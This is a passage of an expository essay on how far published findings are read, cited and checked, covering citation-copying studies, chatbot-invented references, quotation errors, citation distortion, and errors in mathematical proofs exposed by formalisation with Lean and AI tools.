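Nearly three-quarters of these findings had no published randomised trial after about 20 years, even though the articles were prominent and made explicit promises. Some of the 74 were studied further and probably failed in animal studies or early human trials, but companies have little reason to publish why they dropped a project. Others may have been correct but led to treatments that were too toxic, too expensive or less effective than an existing drug. For the same reason, a failed trial does not show that the laboratory finding was wrong. The study is good evidence that few promising findings reach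 the clinic, but it does not show how many were wrong.

### What an uncited paper shows

An uncited paper may still have had readers and users. Garfield's *To Be an Uncited Scientist Is No Cause for Shame* (The Scientist, 1991) gives the example of techniques that other laboratories might copy without citing the report that introduced them. He thought the largest group of uncited papers might be those by new PhDs who condense a dissertation into a short article and then take a job in industry. Harzing's examples of uncited but useful work include laboratory protocols, which other groups download and follow, and engineering reports that solve one specific problem. She also quotes research on biogeography, the study of where species live, which concluded that researchers in the field use "uncited" work extensively. Biogeographers normally describe the databases they draw on without citing them.

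The Web of Science and similar databases can also miss citations. Of the 41 management articles that remained after Harzing's filters, 35 had citations in Google Scholar, and half of the 41 had three or more.

These exceptions help less than they seem to when a reader wants to know whether a paper has been checked. A technician who corrects a faulty step in an uncited protocol has checked it, but the next reader won't know about this fix, which Peterson and Panofsky call organic correction. One citation doesn't guarantee a check either, since the citing author may have mentioned the paper only in passing.

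A lack of citations is also weak evidence that a paper is wrong. In 2003 the chemist Niklaas Buurma and colleagues published experiments on a dispute about whether chemists could learn more about a reaction by preventing the solvent from expanding or contracting. They found that this technically difficult procedure gave no new information. According to Neuroskeptic, the paper went uncited because it ended that line of research, and Buurma said he was proud of it. Chemists who read the paper had no reason to run the experiment, so they had no occasion to cite it, but those who missed it could spend months finding out the same thing.

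## Does a citation show that a finding was read, used or tested?

A citation is good evidence for a finding only if the citing authors have read the paper, and most of them could have noticed an error only by relying on the finding or comparing it with their own results. So 50 citations don't necessarily mean that 50 research teams have vouched for a paper. Researchers have tried to measure how often citing authors read the papers they cite, rely on the findings, or compare them with their own results.

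### Copied misprints

The best-known estimate of how many people read the papers they cite comes from mistakes in reference lists. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury studied references with the wrong volume, page or year, and concluded that only about 20% of the people who cite a paper have read it.

Suppose that 100 papers cite an article that starts on page 1181, and ten of them give the wrong page. Six say 1811, three say 1118 and one says 1187. The inference then goes as follows:

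1. Two authors are unlikely to make the same slip independently, because a four-digit number can go wrong in thousands of ways. Each of the three wrong numbers therefore probably started with one author, and the other seven authors copied the reference from somebody else's list.
2. A correct reference is as easy to copy as an incorrect one. If each original misprint led to two or three copies, each correct reference that an author took from the article itself should have led to about as many.
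3. The proportion of originals among the misprints, three in ten, is therefore an estimate for all 100 references. About 30% of the authors went to the article, and the rest copied.

Simkin and Roychowdhury found 196 misprints in 4,300 citations of a famous physics article by Kosterlitz and Thouless. Of these misprints, 45 were distinct, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. Dividing 45 by 196 gives an estimate that 23% of citers had read the article, and their more careful calculations give between 15% and 22%. *Theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2011) applied the method to 12 well-known physics papers. The estimates for single papers ranged from 11% to 58%, and the estimate for all 12 together was 18%.

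The weak step is the inference that an author who copied a reference didn't read the article. An author can read an article carefully, forget to write down the page number, and later take the reference from another paper's list. Simkin and Roychowdhury concede that nobody can rigorously prove that the copiers didn't read the article, but they think that is the simplest explanation. They argue that before the internet, copying a reference took about as much effort as writing it out from the original, and that anyone who used a faulty reference to find the article would probably have noticed the mistake. Neither argument covers an author who read the article years earlier or got it from a colleague. If half of the copiers had read it in ways like these, the share of readers would be 60% instead of 20%.

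Other objections matter less. Some authors repeated their own earlier misprint, and allowing for this raises the simple estimate for the Kosterlitz and Thouless article from 23% to 29%. Some misprints are also more likely than others, so a few repeats will be coincidences. But even an error that accounted for one misprint in 50 should have appeared about four times among the 196 misprints, far short of the 78 times that one did.

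The 20% estimate could also be too high. Simkin and Roychowdhury counted authors as readers if they took the reference from a trusted source, including a database, even if they never opened the article.

Surveys give more direct evidence. For *Status drives how we cite* (2020), Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues asked researchers about two of the references in a paper they had published in 2015 as corresponding author, and 9,380 responded, covering 17,154 references. For many references, respondents knew little beyond the abstract. They had found about 42% of the references only after the early stage of the project, when they had made many of the main decisions, and they knew these references less well.

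The survey and the misprint study give opposite results for famous papers. In Simkin and Roychowdhury's model, the share of citers who have read a paper falls as it becomes better known, from about four in ten for a paper with ten citations towards two in ten. The authors surveyed said they knew highly cited references better than obscure ones. They may have overstated this, since people pick up the contents of famous papers from textbooks and lectures. Both studies indicate that many authors cite papers they have not read closely, but the survey does not support the 20% figure.

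### References to papers that do not exist

A misprint in a citation leaves some doubt about whether the author read the article, but an author who cites an article that does not exist cannot have read it. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes how large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes invent references, for example by attaching real researchers' names to made-up titles. Some authors then publish these references.

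Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for invented references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint archives and PubMed Central, a collection of journal articles. They searched for the titles of 111 million references in two large databases and then looked for the remaining ones in Google Scholar. Some real sources cannot be found this way, so they took the share of unmatched titles before chatbots became common as the normal error rate and treated the later increase as invented references. By August 2025 the increase amounted to:

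- 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, an archive of biology preprints
- 0.27% in PubMed Central
- 0.39% in arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computing
- 1.91% in SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities

They estimate that the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trend lasted until the end of the year.

Papers in the PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly 14 invented references per 100 papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and others, who found far fewer. In 2025, only one biomedical paper in 458 had an invented reference, and the affected papers had 1.4 on average, which makes about 0.3 per 100 papers. The gap is probably because Topaz and others counted references that they had identified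 as fabricated, whereas unmatched titles can increase for other reasons, such as recent sources that the databases have not yet added. Both studies show a clear increase over time. In the *Lancet* study, the share of affected papers rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

Zhao and colleagues' method also misses some cases. It checks only titles, so it would pass a reference with a real title and venue but entirely wrong authors, like one that *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found in computing education. It also accepts a title if Google Scholar shows that several papers cite it. If authors copy from each other's reference lists as often as Simkin and Roychowdhury believe, some invented references will be copied often enough to pass.

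Smaller studies show the same growth in particular fields. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from three leading language processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers had at least one invented reference, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of the main computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings, though it still calls them rare.

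Reviewers and editors don't reliably catch invented references. Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references and followed them through to journal publication. They estimate that 85.3% of the invented references were still in the published versions. Looking up each reference would have exposed most of the invented ones.

Even the highest of these rates is much smaller than any plausible estimate of the share of citations that go to unread papers. If an author accepts ten references from a chatbot without opening any of them, and all ten happen to exist, nothing in the reference list shows that they were unread. Invented references prove that some authors cite without reading, but they don't help estimate how many do.

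### Does the cited paper support the claim?

Another way to judge how carefully authors read is to compare what they say about a paper with the paper itself. Medical researchers have done this since the 1980s. They call it checking "quotations", which here means any statement an author attributes to a source, even a paraphrase.

Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that had checked 32,074 quotations. About 16.9% of quotations were wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). Major errors, in which the source does not support the claim at all, occurred in 8.0% of quotations. For example, a statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder, cited sources that did not mention the syndrome. Minor errors occurred in 7.8%, such as writing "42 patients" when the source described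 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Some studies also counted citing a review for a result from an earlier paper as an error.

The figure is lower than the same researchers' earlier estimate, which was too high. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) put the total error rate at 25.4%. But many of the original studies reported how many references they had checked, not how many quotations, and authors quote a reference about 1.6 times on average. Dividing the errors by the number of references makes the rate too high. When Baethge and Jergas adjusted the 2015 studies for this, the rate fell to 17.0%. They found no trend in accuracy over the four decades that the studies cover.

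The true error rate may be somewhat higher than 16.9%, because the 24 studies that needed no adjustment gave a rate of 21.5%. The studies vary so much that Baethge and Jergas would expect a new one to find a rate between 5% and 46%. Journals with higher impact factors had slightly fewer errors, but the difference is too small for a reader to rely on a journal's prestige.

An error rate of 17% is compatible with many authors not reading what they cite. Authors can describe a paper correctly from its abstract or from what another paper says about it, so accurate quotation is weak evidence that they opened the source. They can also copy other people's mistakes. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe a study of seven papers that quoted a passage from a book by Ortega and also cited an article that had misquoted it in three places. Six of the seven repeated all three mistakes, which is stronger evidence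 of copying without reading than a wrong page number, though seven is a very small sample.

Misquotation also creates errors that checking the original study would not find. If a paper correctly reports a small effect in rats and later papers cite it for a large effect in people, a replication in rats would succeed without correcting the false claim about people. In an earlier study, Baethge judged 21% of wrong quotations to be highly important to the message of the citing paper and only 5% to be negligible.

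### How many citations involve real use?

An author may read a paper and describe it correctly without depending on it. Teplitskiy and colleagues asked authors how much each reference had influenced their research choices, on a scale from 1 (the citing paper would have been very similar without it) to 5 (it motivated the whole project). Excluding self-citations, 54% of the references scored 1 or 2. A score of 2 meant that the reference had affected a small part of the citing paper, such as a sentence or two in the discussion.

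Other researchers have used people who did not write the citing paper, or have trained software to sort citations. Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni, in *Identifying Meaningful Citations*, defined a citation as important if the new work uses or extends the cited work. They labelled a set of examples and trained a program to recognise others. Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues (2016) labelled nearly 2,000 citations by their function and by how central they were to the citing paper, then used a program to label the literature of natural language processing. How many citations such studies count as important depends on how strict the question is:

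| Who judged the citations | What they were asked | Share that qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of the citing papers (Teplitskiy and colleagues) | Did the reference have at least a moderate influence on your research choices? | 46% |
| Authors of the citing papers (Teplitskiy and colleagues) | Did it have a major or very major influence, such as on the choice of theory or method? | 6% to 21%, depending on how many citations the reference has |
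| Authors who volunteered 100 of their papers (Lemire, 2013) | Which of your references were really influential? | About 3 in 30 |
| Annotators in several studies that Pride and Knoth reviewed (Lemire, 2017) | Was the citation influential? | 10.3% to 17.9% |

The rows may share data, because Pride and Knoth's review probably includes the data that Lemire helped to collect. But authors and annotators agree fairly well that in between a tenth and a fifth of citations, the citing paper relied substantially on the cited work.

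Only about 15% of the 63,049 authors whom Teplitskiy and colleagues emailed reached the last page of the survey, and those who did may be more conscientious about their references. The sample was also as likely to include a rarely cited paper as a highly cited one. Highly cited papers are far more common in real reference lists and tend to be more influential, so 54% probably overstates the share of citations with little influence.

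A finding can also influence a project that doesn't rely on it. The public-speaking course that included power posing, for example, was not harmed by the finding being false. The share of citations in which a false finding would have caused the citing authors trouble must therefore be lower than the share with major influence, but nobody has measured how much lower.

Highly cited papers are more likely to influence the work that cites them. In the survey, a reference with one citation had a 6.2% chance of being a major influence, compared with 15.6% for one with 1,000 citations and 20.6% for one with 10,000. Part of the reason is that researchers can't read everything and use citation counts to decide what to read first, as *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) explains. Teplitskiy and colleagues tested this by showing a random 15% of respondents how often other papers had cited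 the reference. Respondents who saw a low count rated the reference lower overall, while a high count made no substantial difference. So papers that few people have examined seem less worth examining, whatever their quality.

### How many citations record a disagreement?

Some citations report that a finding did not hold up. Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl (2015), in *The incidence and role of negative citations in science*, looked for them in 15,731 articles that the *Journal of Immunology* published from 1998 to 2007. Immunologists read 15,000 sentences with citations and marked as negative those that reported a failure to replicate, a disagreement or an inconsistency with earlier work. In a typical example, a researcher wrote that the new data contrasted with a previous study that had used a similar protein. Catalini and his colleagues then trained a program on these sentences and used it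 to classify all 762,355 citations.

The program classified 18,304 citations (2.4%) as negative. They appeared in 31% of the articles and were to 7.1% of the papers cited in the journal. A manual check of 2,860 citations in mathematics articles from another journal, *PLOS ONE*, found that a similar share, 1.7%, were negative.

These figures are more encouraging than the counts of replications. Nearly a third of the immunology articles disagreed with at least one earlier paper. The share of papers that met with disagreement, 7.1%, is far above any estimate of how many findings a replication study has targeted, and it is an underestimate because it includes criticism from only one journal. Negative citations went mainly to prominent papers and were most likely in the first few years after publication, when a warning is most useful. About 84% appeared in the results or discussion sections, compared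 with 42% of other citations, which suggests that authors were comparing findings and not just objecting to theory.

But a paper can report a disagreement with an earlier result without having tested it. The researchers may have used different mice or a different dose and never set out to check the old result. Authors may also keep some disagreements out of print. They were less likely to criticise people working within 150 miles of them, and Catalini and colleagues suggest that criticising a local colleague may have bad social consequences, or that people settle such matters in conversation. As with failed replications, the criticism had little effect on later citations, and negatively cited papers fell slightly behind comparable papers only after eight years or more.

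We can't estimate from the 2.4% how many citations record a test, because the program put confirmations in the same category as passing mentions. If about half of the comparisons that immunologists published had contradicted the earlier result, similar to the failure rate of replications in SCORE, then about 5% of citations would report a comparison. If only 7% of the comparisons had contradicted it, as with the published claims about drugs and genes described earlier, the figure would be 34%.

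### A belief built by citing reviews

Citations can also make a claim look better tested than it is. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one claim through the whole English-language medical literature. The claim was that muscle cells in patients with inclusion body myositis, a wasting disease, produce beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the cells. He found 242 papers that discussed the claim and 675 citations among those papers.

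Greenberg compared how often authors cited ten papers that had reported experiments on the question. Four papers, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and six weakened or contradicted it. In three of the six, independent laboratories had examined 35 patients, of whom 28 had no affected muscle fibres and the other seven had five or fewer, out of the thousands in a typical sample. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these experiments, although nobody had published a rebuttal of the other six. Even the laboratory behind the supportive papers, which had also produced two of the critical ones, almost never cited its own unfavourable results.

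Most of the growth in support came from papers with no new data on the question. Greenberg counted chains of citations, in which one paper cites another for the claim, that paper cites a third, and so on. By 2007 there were about 220,000 supportive chains, and 95% of them passed through four review articles by the same research group. An author who read those reviews would have found the supportive experiments but not the others.

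People also stated the claim with more certainty as they repeated it. One of the original papers said that the amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, but a later paper cited it and stated without qualification that the deposits come before other damage. Three papers cited one of the critical studies as confirming the claim. Greenberg also obtained nine successful grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health that discussed the claim, and eight contained the same kinds of distortion.

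He also ran a simulation in which every paper that made the claim cited the critical experiments available at the time. Five of the six critical papers became as authoritative as the supportive ones, by a measure similar to the one search engines use to rank web pages. Selective citation had therefore made the question look settled when the published experiments left it open.

Greenberg's case shows that hundreds of supportive citations can accumulate around a few experiments from one laboratory even when contrary evidence has been published. It cannot show how common such distortion is, because he chose the claim partly for its wide acceptance. He did not test whether the claim is true, and his analysis depends on his reading of what each paper meant, though a colleague checked 17% of the papers.

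### What a citation count can support

A citation count sets an upper limit on documented use. If a database lists ten papers that cite a finding, at most ten papers in that database both relied on it and cited it, and by the annotators' estimates only one or two did. The limit doesn't cover uncited use, such as a laboratory following a protocol it doesn't cite.

The limit is most informative when it is low. In the survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues, each citation of a little-cited paper had roughly a 7% chance of reflecting major influence. If citations are independent, a paper with five has only about a 30% chance of having had a major influence on at least one of the papers that cite it. Most papers with a few citations, like papers with none, have therefore probably not had a major influence on later research.

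A finding may have been checked more or fewer times than it has been cited. A laboratory that fails to reproduce a result and moves on without publishing leaves no citation. The four supportive papers in Greenberg's network received about 200 citations for the amyloid claim, but nearly all the citing authors ignored the experiments that had cast doubt on it. To find out whether anyone has tested a finding, someone has to read the citing papers, as the reviewers of the 2010 *American Economic Review* volume did, and also look for relevant experiments that those papers leave out.

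## How do errors in published proofs come to light?

Several false results in mathematics have survived more than 40 years of use, although later use should be more likely to expose errors there than in other fields. A mathematician who uses a published theorem makes it a step in a new proof, and that proof fails if the theorem is false, whereas a psychologist can cite an experiment without relying on it.

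### What happens when a proof relies on a false result

Suppose a good journal published the lemma (a minor theorem used to prove others) that 2^p − 1 is prime whenever p is prime. This holds for p = 2, 3, 5 and 7, which give 3, 7, 31 and 127, but fails for p = 11, because 2^11 − 1 is 2,047, or 23 × 89. Since there are infinitely many primes p, somebody could use the lemma to prove in one line that infinitely many primes are one less than a power of two. A reviewer would have little reason for suspicion, because the reasoning would be sound apart from the lemma and many mathematicians have long believed the conclusion.

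A false finding about stress hormones can make a treatment fail, but a false lemma makes an author's work easier by letting them prove things that a true lemma would not. The steps of the new proof follow from the lemma whether or not it is true, so completing the proof is almost no evidence for the lemma. The author may notice the problem if a consequence of the lemma contradicts something already known. Otherwise somebody has to reread the lemma's proof or look for a counterexample, a case in which the claim is false.

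### Errors that lasted for decades

D. J. Bernstein, in *Proof errors*, lists published proofs in which somebody later found a mistake. Five of them show how long discovery can take:

| Published result | Published | Error reported | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roos's theorem in homological algebra | 1961 | 2002 | Neeman outlined a counterexample |
| Baker's argument about functions of complex numbers | 1970 | 2018 | Duval noticed a flaw, and Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith showed that the claim is false |
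| Roby's Lemma 8, in algebra | 1976 | 2024 | A team was rewriting the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for a computer to check |
| Rogaway's security proof for an encryption scheme | 2004 | 2018 | Inoue and Minematsu found practical attacks |
| McGrew and Fluhrer's security proof for another scheme | 2007 | 2024 | Two teams independently found the error |

Roos's theorem concerns infinite sequences of algebraic objects. Roughly, it states that for one well-behaved kind of sequence, a quantity that measures what goes wrong in passing to the limit is always zero. Neeman wrote that many people had known and used the theorem. Their use of it led to no public refutation for 41 years.

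Baker's argument implicitly relied on the false claim that certain regions must break into separate pieces. Other mathematicians reused the argument to prove generalisations and extensions, so the flaw spread to papers that did not depend on his original conclusion. Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith published a refutation of the claim together with a summary of the affected papers.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London described the error in Roby's lemma in December 2024. He also alluded to errors in an appendix on the same topic in a 1978 book by Berthelot and Ogus. A reader who doubted Roby's paper and checked the book could have been reassured by a second faulty account.

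Unlike results in pure mathematics, the two encryption schemes had people with a motive to break them. If a security proof is wrong, the scheme may be open to attack, and an attack is hard to dismiss. One of the schemes was also an international standard. Yet the errors lasted 14 and 17 years, perhaps because a published proof of security discourages people from looking for attacks.

Sixteen entries on Bernstein's list give both the year of the faulty paper and the year of the report, and the median gap is about ten years. The true delay could be longer, because the list leaves out errors that nobody has found yet, or shorter, because errors that users find quickly may never become well known enough to list. Bernstein does not claim that the list is complete, or that each entry is the first report of its error.

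Errors sometimes come to light quickly when other mathematicians use a paper. In January 2025 Daniel Litt described how an attempt to prove a conjecture ran into one wrong paper after another, all recently published. In October 2026 Alonso Castillo-Ramirez reported an error in a 2023 paper and alluded to errors in four others, out of a few dozen. In both cases mathematicians seem to have been working closely with the arguments. Someone who uses only the statement of a theorem is much less likely to notice a mistake.

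### Why mathematicians leave trusted arguments unchecked

In a 2014 explanation that Bernstein quotes, the Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky wrote that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author, is hard to check and resembles arguments they know to be correct. Each condition discourages checking. Readers are less likely to find an error in a trusted author's work, a difficult argument takes more effort to check, and a familiar-looking one lets readers feel they have followed it when they have only recognised its general form. Technical lemmas by leading specialists often meet all three conditions, and other specialists are likely to need them.

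In an interview with VICE, *Un teórico de los números teme que todo lo que sabemos sobre las matemáticas esté mal*, Buzzard described how such trust spreads. A new proof may cite 20 papers, some of them 1,000 pages long. If a respected mathematician relies on one of these papers, many others accept both it and the new proof without checking either. Buzzard thought it possible, but very unlikely, that some major mathematical results rest on unsound foundations.

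Teaching a theorem doesn't reliably expose a gap in its proof either. *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), a news report, describes a theorem that the game theorist Robert Aumann published in 1976. The economist Scott Kominers had taught it dozens of times at Harvard and built on it in his research. In 2026 the company Axiom Math, which develops software for checking proofs, found that Aumann had stated an assumption without proving it. When Kominers called his colleagues, they told him that this made sense and that Aumann knew it. They may have been right, and a gap in a proof does not make the theorem false. But they first relied on Aumann's reputation, much as Voevodsky described.

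### How formalisation finds errors

The errors in Roby's lemma and Aumann's proof both came to light through formalisation, which means rewriting a mathematical argument in a language that lets a computer check every step. The checking software is called a proof assistant, and in most of the cases below it is Lean. A formaliser writes the definitions and the theorem in Lean, then supplies the proof. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from what comes before, so nobody can skip a step because the author is famous or the claim looks familiar.

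When a step fails, the formaliser has to work out why. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AI tools to formalise a large body of group theory. In *FormaTheoria*, they explain that the formaliser may have mistranslated the statement or overlooked an earlier result that the proof needs, or the source may contain a mistake. These causes are hard to tell apart at first, and Nie and colleagues leave the cases that need mathematical judgement to people.

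A counterexample can show that a published theorem is false. Joseph Tooby-Smith of the University of Bath found one while formalising a widely cited 2006 physics paper on the stability of a model with two Higgs fields, according to the Greek news site Newsbomb's *Για πρώτη φορά, υπολογιστής εντοπίζει σφάλμα σε σημαντική μελέτη φυσικής*. He was not looking for errors. The paper stated that a certain condition guaranteed stability, but he found a case that met the condition and was not stable. The mistake undermines the paper's theorem, though he thinks it unlikely to cause problems for later papers that relied on it. As with the example of the prime numbers, a false claim does no harm to people who happen to use it only where it holds.

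Some formalisers take published results as given and prove only what is new. A project on the Lebrun–Salamon conjecture in geometry began by assuming that 48 literature sources were correct. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) reports that an AI agent then traced wrong claims to two of them. One was an error in the published literature, which the team had translated faithfully. In the other, the team's formal version did not match the source. The proof assistant Lean would not easily have revealed either, because deriving a contradiction from the false assumptions would have been difficult. The team then began to replace the assumptions with formal proofs.

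### The classification of finite simple groups

The largest test of this kind so far concerns a theorem that lists all finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations that one can combine and reverse, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

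Specialists had already repaired the proof of the classification of finite simple groups more than once. Nie and colleagues recount that the case of the "quasithin" groups remained a gap for more than two decades after the theorem was announced, until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled it with a two-volume work. Harada and Solomon later supplied another case that the proof had omitted.

In October 2026 Axiom announced that it had formalised the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days, with dozens of AI agents producing about 43.1 million lines of Lean. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues on the project's website, reports an issue in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a step in the classification. The team proved the theorem another way.

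The Chinese news report *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (Huxiu, 2026) says that John Walter published a proof in 1986 that depended on a claim which fails for a group called PSL₂(49). Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two specialists in the classification of finite simple groups, to prove a new theorem that closes the gap. The problem took 40 years to become public, even though PSL₂(49) has only 58,800 elements, far fewer than many of the groups in the classification.

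According to Bernstein, Axiom's paper gives counterexamples to more than 30 published claims connected with the classification. Huxiu counts 34 major deviations in the original proof, or about one for every 440 pages, and these presumably overlap with the claims Bernstein describes. Cureton and colleagues single out only the Unbalanced Group Theorem on the website's front page, so the other problems may have been easier to repair.

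Mathematicians often use the classification, but almost all of them use only the final list of groups. If the list is correct, a false step in its proof does not affect them. Even heavy use of a theorem may therefore leave the intermediate claims in its proof untested, and another specialist may later rely on one of those claims in another context.

### How common are errors in proofs?

Three estimates come from different kinds of check. In 2019 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport counted errors in papers that the algebraist George Bergman had reviewed after publication for Mathematical Reviews. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, used AI models to scan arXiv papers for errors. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, compared theorems in a leading journal with formal versions.

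| Check | What counted as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lamport's count of Bergman's reviews | An incorrect statement in a proof or result that the author believed to be correct | One-third of 51 papers |
| Rivin's scan | A mistake or gap identified by an automated system | About 10% of the 48,996 papers in his results table |
| Browning and colleagues' audit | A missing assumption that makes the stated theorem false | 7 of 50 papers |

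Lamport's figure counts only the errors that Bergman, a very careful reader, found, so the true rate in those papers may be higher. But it includes small slips that don't affect the main result, and 51 papers in one reviewer's specialities can't represent mathematics as a whole. The figure is useful mainly as a sign of how many errors get past authors and journal referees but turn up when an expert reads a paper closely.

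Rivin's scan covers far more papers but is much harder to trust. His system writes its own proof of a paper's claim and compares it with the published one. Reported error rates ranged from 3.6% in geometric topology to 11.4% in dynamical systems and 13.6% in a small sample from history and overview. Rivin gives no figure for how many of the reported errors a mathematician confirmed. This matters because if the system wrongly flagged one correct paper in ten, it would report a 10% error rate in a literature with no errors.

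His examples include seven papers by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler that the scan flagged, and in four of them the system judged that its own argument was wrong as well. His paper gives the number of papers as over 37,000 in one place and over 65,000 in another, and neither matches the total in the table. It also reports an error rate for category theory of 6.1% in the results and 0% in the discussion. The scan may well have found many real errors, but its percentages are not reliable estimates.

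Browning and colleagues did a narrower but better check. They spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 *Annals* papers published since 2020 into Lean by hand. They reviewed each formal statement themselves, then had AI models look for discrepancies. The AI audit found seven papers with missing assumptions that made the theorem false as printed.

Nearly all the omissions were trivial. One theorem about polynomials is false for degree 2, so it must require a degree of at least 3. Another, by four authors including the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers and Terence Tao, needs a set to be non-empty. The published list of slips covers nine papers, including two whose slips human reviewers had already caught. One of those two slips was a definition with "least" where the author meant "greatest". Counting all nine, 18% of the papers had a slip in the statement of a main result.

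Browning and colleagues examined only the theorems' statements, so this rate doesn't estimate how many *Annals* proofs are wrong. They also started with the theorems that were easiest to write in Lean, and the 50 papers are about a quarter of those the journal published in the period. Still, while specialists will supply the missing condition without thinking, somebody from another field, or a computer program, may apply the theorem as written to the one case where it fails.

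### Are most theorems with faulty proofs true anyway?

Mathematicians often say that errors in proofs matter less than they seem to, because most of the affected theorems turn out to be true or need only a small repair. On this view, specialists have good reasons to believe a theorem besides its written proof, such as examples, related results and a sense of how the subject fits together.

The *Annals* dataset supports this. By 2 October 2026, outside teams had submitted formal proofs, mostly produced with AI, for 40 of the 50 theorems in their corrected form. Those 40 theorems are almost certainly true. The other ten have no accepted formal proof yet, but they may just be harder. A new formal proof doesn't have to follow the published one, so these results provide little evidence about whether the original arguments were correct. Theorems in the *Annals* also probably hold up better than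 average.

People who formalise proofs report something similar from experience. In a mailing-list discussion among users of the proof assistant Isabelle, including Paulson and Weber, a contributor signing as Manuel wrote that he had found numerous mistakes in the literature over a few years. Most were easy to fix, and people sometimes told him that they were not really mistakes. He thought such corrections usually go unpublished because they are too minor. Even for less trivial mistakes, he reckoned the chance of the authors answering a polite email was 50:50.

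Some corrections are never published, and the errors that people write papers about are the serious ones, so the record of known errors looks worse than the typical case. Bernstein's list is subject to this bias, but it includes results that nobody could rescue at the time. Semyon Alesker retracted a theorem from the *Annals* eight years after publication and wrote that he did not know whether it was true. Daniel Biss and Benson Farb retracted a 2005 theorem and said that others should treat the question as open. Baker's and Roos's claims were false. In 2022 Mario Berta and colleagues found an error in a 2010 proof in quantum information theory and wrote that the error put a number of established results into question.

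The reply is probably right about most main theorems in leading journals, but it is less reassuring for anyone who relies on other parts of a paper. Walter's claim was false although the theorem he wanted to prove is true, and mathematicians who reused Baker's argument repeated its flaw. When minor corrections stay in private emails, the printed version remains wrong.

### What a proof assistant guarantees

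Buzzard's July 2026 post for the Xena Project, *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, describes a counterexample found by an AI model. In an ordinary group with four elements, combining four copies of any element gives the identity, the element that changes nothing. About 60 years ago Alexander Grothendieck asked whether a similar rule holds for group schemes, which are geometric objects with a group structure. Buzzard had once spent a week on the problem without success. That July, a colleague told him that OpenAI's model Sol had found a group scheme of order 4 that breaks the rule. Grothendieck had only asked a question, so the counterexample didn't expose an error in a published proof.

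Buzzard declined to read the 12-page argument and asked for a Lean version, which another AI model produced within four hours. He then checked the counterexample in less than five minutes, without having to follow the argument. He confirmed that the statement used only concepts from Mathlib, the main community library for Lean, so its terms had their usual mathematical meanings. He also confirmed that the statement was that a counterexample existed, and that Lean accepted the proof.

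Lean did only the last part of this check. Its kernel, a small program, verifies that each step of a proof follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file. It cannot check whether the definitions and the final statement match what the author meant. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) gives a toy example. If a library defines "IsPrime" to mean a prime number greater than 3, Lean will accept a correct proof that every number with this property leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. A reader who assumes that "IsPrime" means prime will think this is true of all primes, though it fails for 2 and 3.

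Mistakes in formalising statements are common, even among experts. Browning and colleagues found mistakes of their own in 11 of 50 statements that they had already reviewed by hand. They also report 511 corrections to wrongly formalised statements in FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 statements in Lean. In a small pilot by Nie and colleagues, AI translated ten items from the literature into Lean, and only six of the translations were correct without review.

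A definition can also be so strict that nothing satisfies it. A theorem about all such objects is then true only because there are none, and a proof assistant will accept it. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture* paper treats this as a serious risk. It puts a higher priority on constructing examples in Lean of the objects it studies, which would prove that they exist, than on reducing the number of assumptions it takes from the literature.

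Some theorems have formal statements that are easier for readers to check than others. Guu points out that Fermat's Last Theorem mentions only positive whole numbers, addition, equality and powers, so anyone can inspect its statement quickly. Guu's project formalised a result that connects the Monster, the largest of the exceptional finite simple groups, to an important function in number theory. The statement is only a few lines long, but it relies on definitions spread across two very large code collections. A related project proved a weaker version of a well-known conjecture about the Monster, showing that groups with the right properties exist but not that they are the groups the conjecture names.

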